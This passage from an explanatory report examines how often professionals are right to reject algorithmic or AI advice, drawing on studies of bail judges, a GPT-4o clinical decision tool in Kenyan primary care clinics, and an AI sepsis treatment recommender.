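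Without this random assignment, the researchers could have assumed only that between none and all of the detained defendants would have offended. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then have been anything from 0% to 98%.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, though with a standard error of 14 points, the true share could plausibly range from about 40% to nearly all.

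A simpler comparison also shows that the judges selected poorly. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to more offences in total, at 14.7 per 100 defendants instead of about 13.

The judges' record doesn't seem to reflect a willingness to accept more missed court dates in order to prevent the most serious crimes. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its harm to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences.

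### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The researchers could not reliably identify these judges because the estimates for individuals were too imprecise, so they compared judges who had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm with everyone else. The judges who were probably worse raised misconduct by an average of 3.5 points relative to the algorithm. The remaining judges, a larger group than the best 10%, lowered it by an average of 1.5 points.

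The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges were better. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but this was one of several characteristics tested, so it could be a chance finding.

The two groups of judges seem to have differed in how well they used information the algorithm didn't have. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the same facts that the algorithm used. If the judges had made the predicted decisions, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so they must have used other helpful information. The other judges' actual decisions were worse than the predicted ones, which suggests that the other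 information they used misled them.

For example, the weaker judges put more weight on an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number, neither of which was a good predictor of misconduct. They put less weight on warnings in the case report, such as a threat to a victim, which were better predictors. They also overreacted to shocking events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release unrelated defendants over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no such change. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

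Private information can thus justify overruling the AI, but experts who have it may not use it well. These judges also had little of it, because they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant. A doctor can examine the patient, so the result may understate what a clinician can add.

Angelova and colleagues cite mixed evidence from other fields. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

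### Unresolved warnings in Nairobi clinics

Some of the best field evidence from medicine comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits to 15 of its clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most of the primary care there. As they filled in a patient's record, a tool running OpenAI's GPT-4o checked it for mistakes. A green mark meant no concern, a yellow one moderate concern, and a red pop-up a safety-critical problem. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning but could leave their decision unchanged.

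Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. It also ran in the background for the others, which let the researchers see what warnings those clinicians would have received. At first, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red warning unresolved, so showing clinicians the warnings had made little difference.

Penda's staff reviewed the red warnings and found them generally sound. They then arranged for colleagues to coach clinicians and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. Engineers had also made the tool faster. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

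Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often they found errors in the group with the tool (95% intervals in brackets).

| Type of error | First month | After active rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
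| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Errors in diagnosis and treatment fell further once clinicians resolved more warnings, as one would expect if they had been ignoring good advice. However, the intervals for the two periods overlap. The tool also prompted clinicians to write longer notes, which may have made their care look better to physicians who saw only the records. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

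Clinicians did not reject every warning they left unresolved. Korom and colleagues point out that clinicians may not have seen or read a warning, or may have chosen not to act on it. In the first weeks, the tool did not display red warnings reliably. One infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool repeatedly recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw this advice.

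Clinicians also had some good reasons to disagree. One complained of red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Others wanted the tool to reflect Kenyan guidelines and the drugs available locally. Among visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, the reviewing physicians found a significant diagnostic error in 46%, compared with 21% when the tool had raised no concern. The warnings were informative, but in more than half of these visits the reviewers saw no serious mistake. (These figures include visits by clinicians who never saw the warnings, and two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed.)

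Memories of early faults may also have contributed. About 13% of clinicians' ratings of the tool's responses were negative in the first two weeks, while staff were still adjusting it, compared with 4 to 7% later. Unresolved warnings became less common over the same period, but coaching and comparison with peers could also explain that. To isolate the effect of memory, Penda would need to compare clinicians who had used the early version with those who started later.

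### A panel's verdict on 1,000 warnings

In a later randomised trial of almost the same tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues examined more directly whether clinicians were right to disregard its warnings. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The panel rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and it also judged whether each clinician's response was justified. Readers can work out the last column of the table by matching the counts in the paper's flow diagram to its published totals.

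| Clinician's response | Number of warnings | Response justified, according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The paper reports that 28% of all the clinicians' decisions were justified, but most of those were decisions to follow the advice. When clinicians rejected the advice outright, the panel thought they had good reason only about one time in twelve.

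The experts' judgment may be too harsh, because they worked from records and a clinician might have had an unrecorded reason, such as a patient's refusal or a drug that was out of stock. The experts may also have found the AI's written advice persuasive in itself.

An unjustified rejection did not necessarily harm the patient either. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Some ignored warnings may have concerned problems that would not affect a patient within two weeks. With so few failures, the trial could also easily have missed a modest benefit.

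### When resistance was correct

Clinicians have more reason to resist AI advice when the AI is weak in the cases that most need a second opinion. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied such a system in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. It recommends fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis by finding the 100 most similar situations in past patients' records and picking the treatment with the lowest death rate. If doctors gave those patients many different treatments, each death rate may be based on only a few people.

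The researchers first tested the system on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations had better estimated results than the original clinicians' decisions. For patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems, and for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely, the estimates slightly favoured the clinicians, though the difference could be due to chance. Compared with the clinicians, the system did better among severely ill patients as a group than in these two groups, so a clinician could not identify its weaknesses from severity alone.

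Next, 228 US critical care physicians each decided up to six complex cases, choosing among 14 to 16 treatment plans per case. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice. Each physician decided one case unaided and received advice on the rest in one of three formats.

| Advice | Best-rated plan chosen | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
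|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Several options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by copying it. They also did better than physicians without advice, though that difference could be due to chance. They chose exactly what the AI recommended in only 27% of cases, which would look like severe under-reliance if one simply counted how often they accepted or rejected advice.

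When the AI's advice was poor, the physicians tended to adjust it rather than ignore it. They chose a plan one step away, for instance by accepting the amount of fluid but changing the vasopressors. These neighbouring plans were much more likely to be among the best than plans further from the advice. Several physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

Even so, the physicians were not very selective about which advice they resisted. Seeing the recommendation made them more likely to choose exactly that treatment, and the increase was not clearly larger for good advice than for poor advice. The researchers also picked the six cases for their complexity, so the experiment cannot show how often resistance would be correct across all patients with sepsis.

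### How much rejection good reasons can explain

In the experiments where the AI was usually right when it disagreed with the professional, good reasons could explain perhaps half of the rejections at most. In the six simulated second-opinion studies, participants were right in about 40% of their rejections, and some of those were probably lucky. In the prostate study, caution could justify at most 55% of the rejections, the 79 in which radiologists kept a cancer diagnosis against the AI's advice.

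In the field studies, good reasons can explain fewer of the rejections. The panel in the Kenyan trial accepted 8% of outright rejections as justified, and only about one bail judge in ten improved on the algorithm. Good reasons can explain most rejections only when the AI is weak in the disputed cases, as in the sepsis experiment, or when nearly all the alerts that contradict the professional are false.
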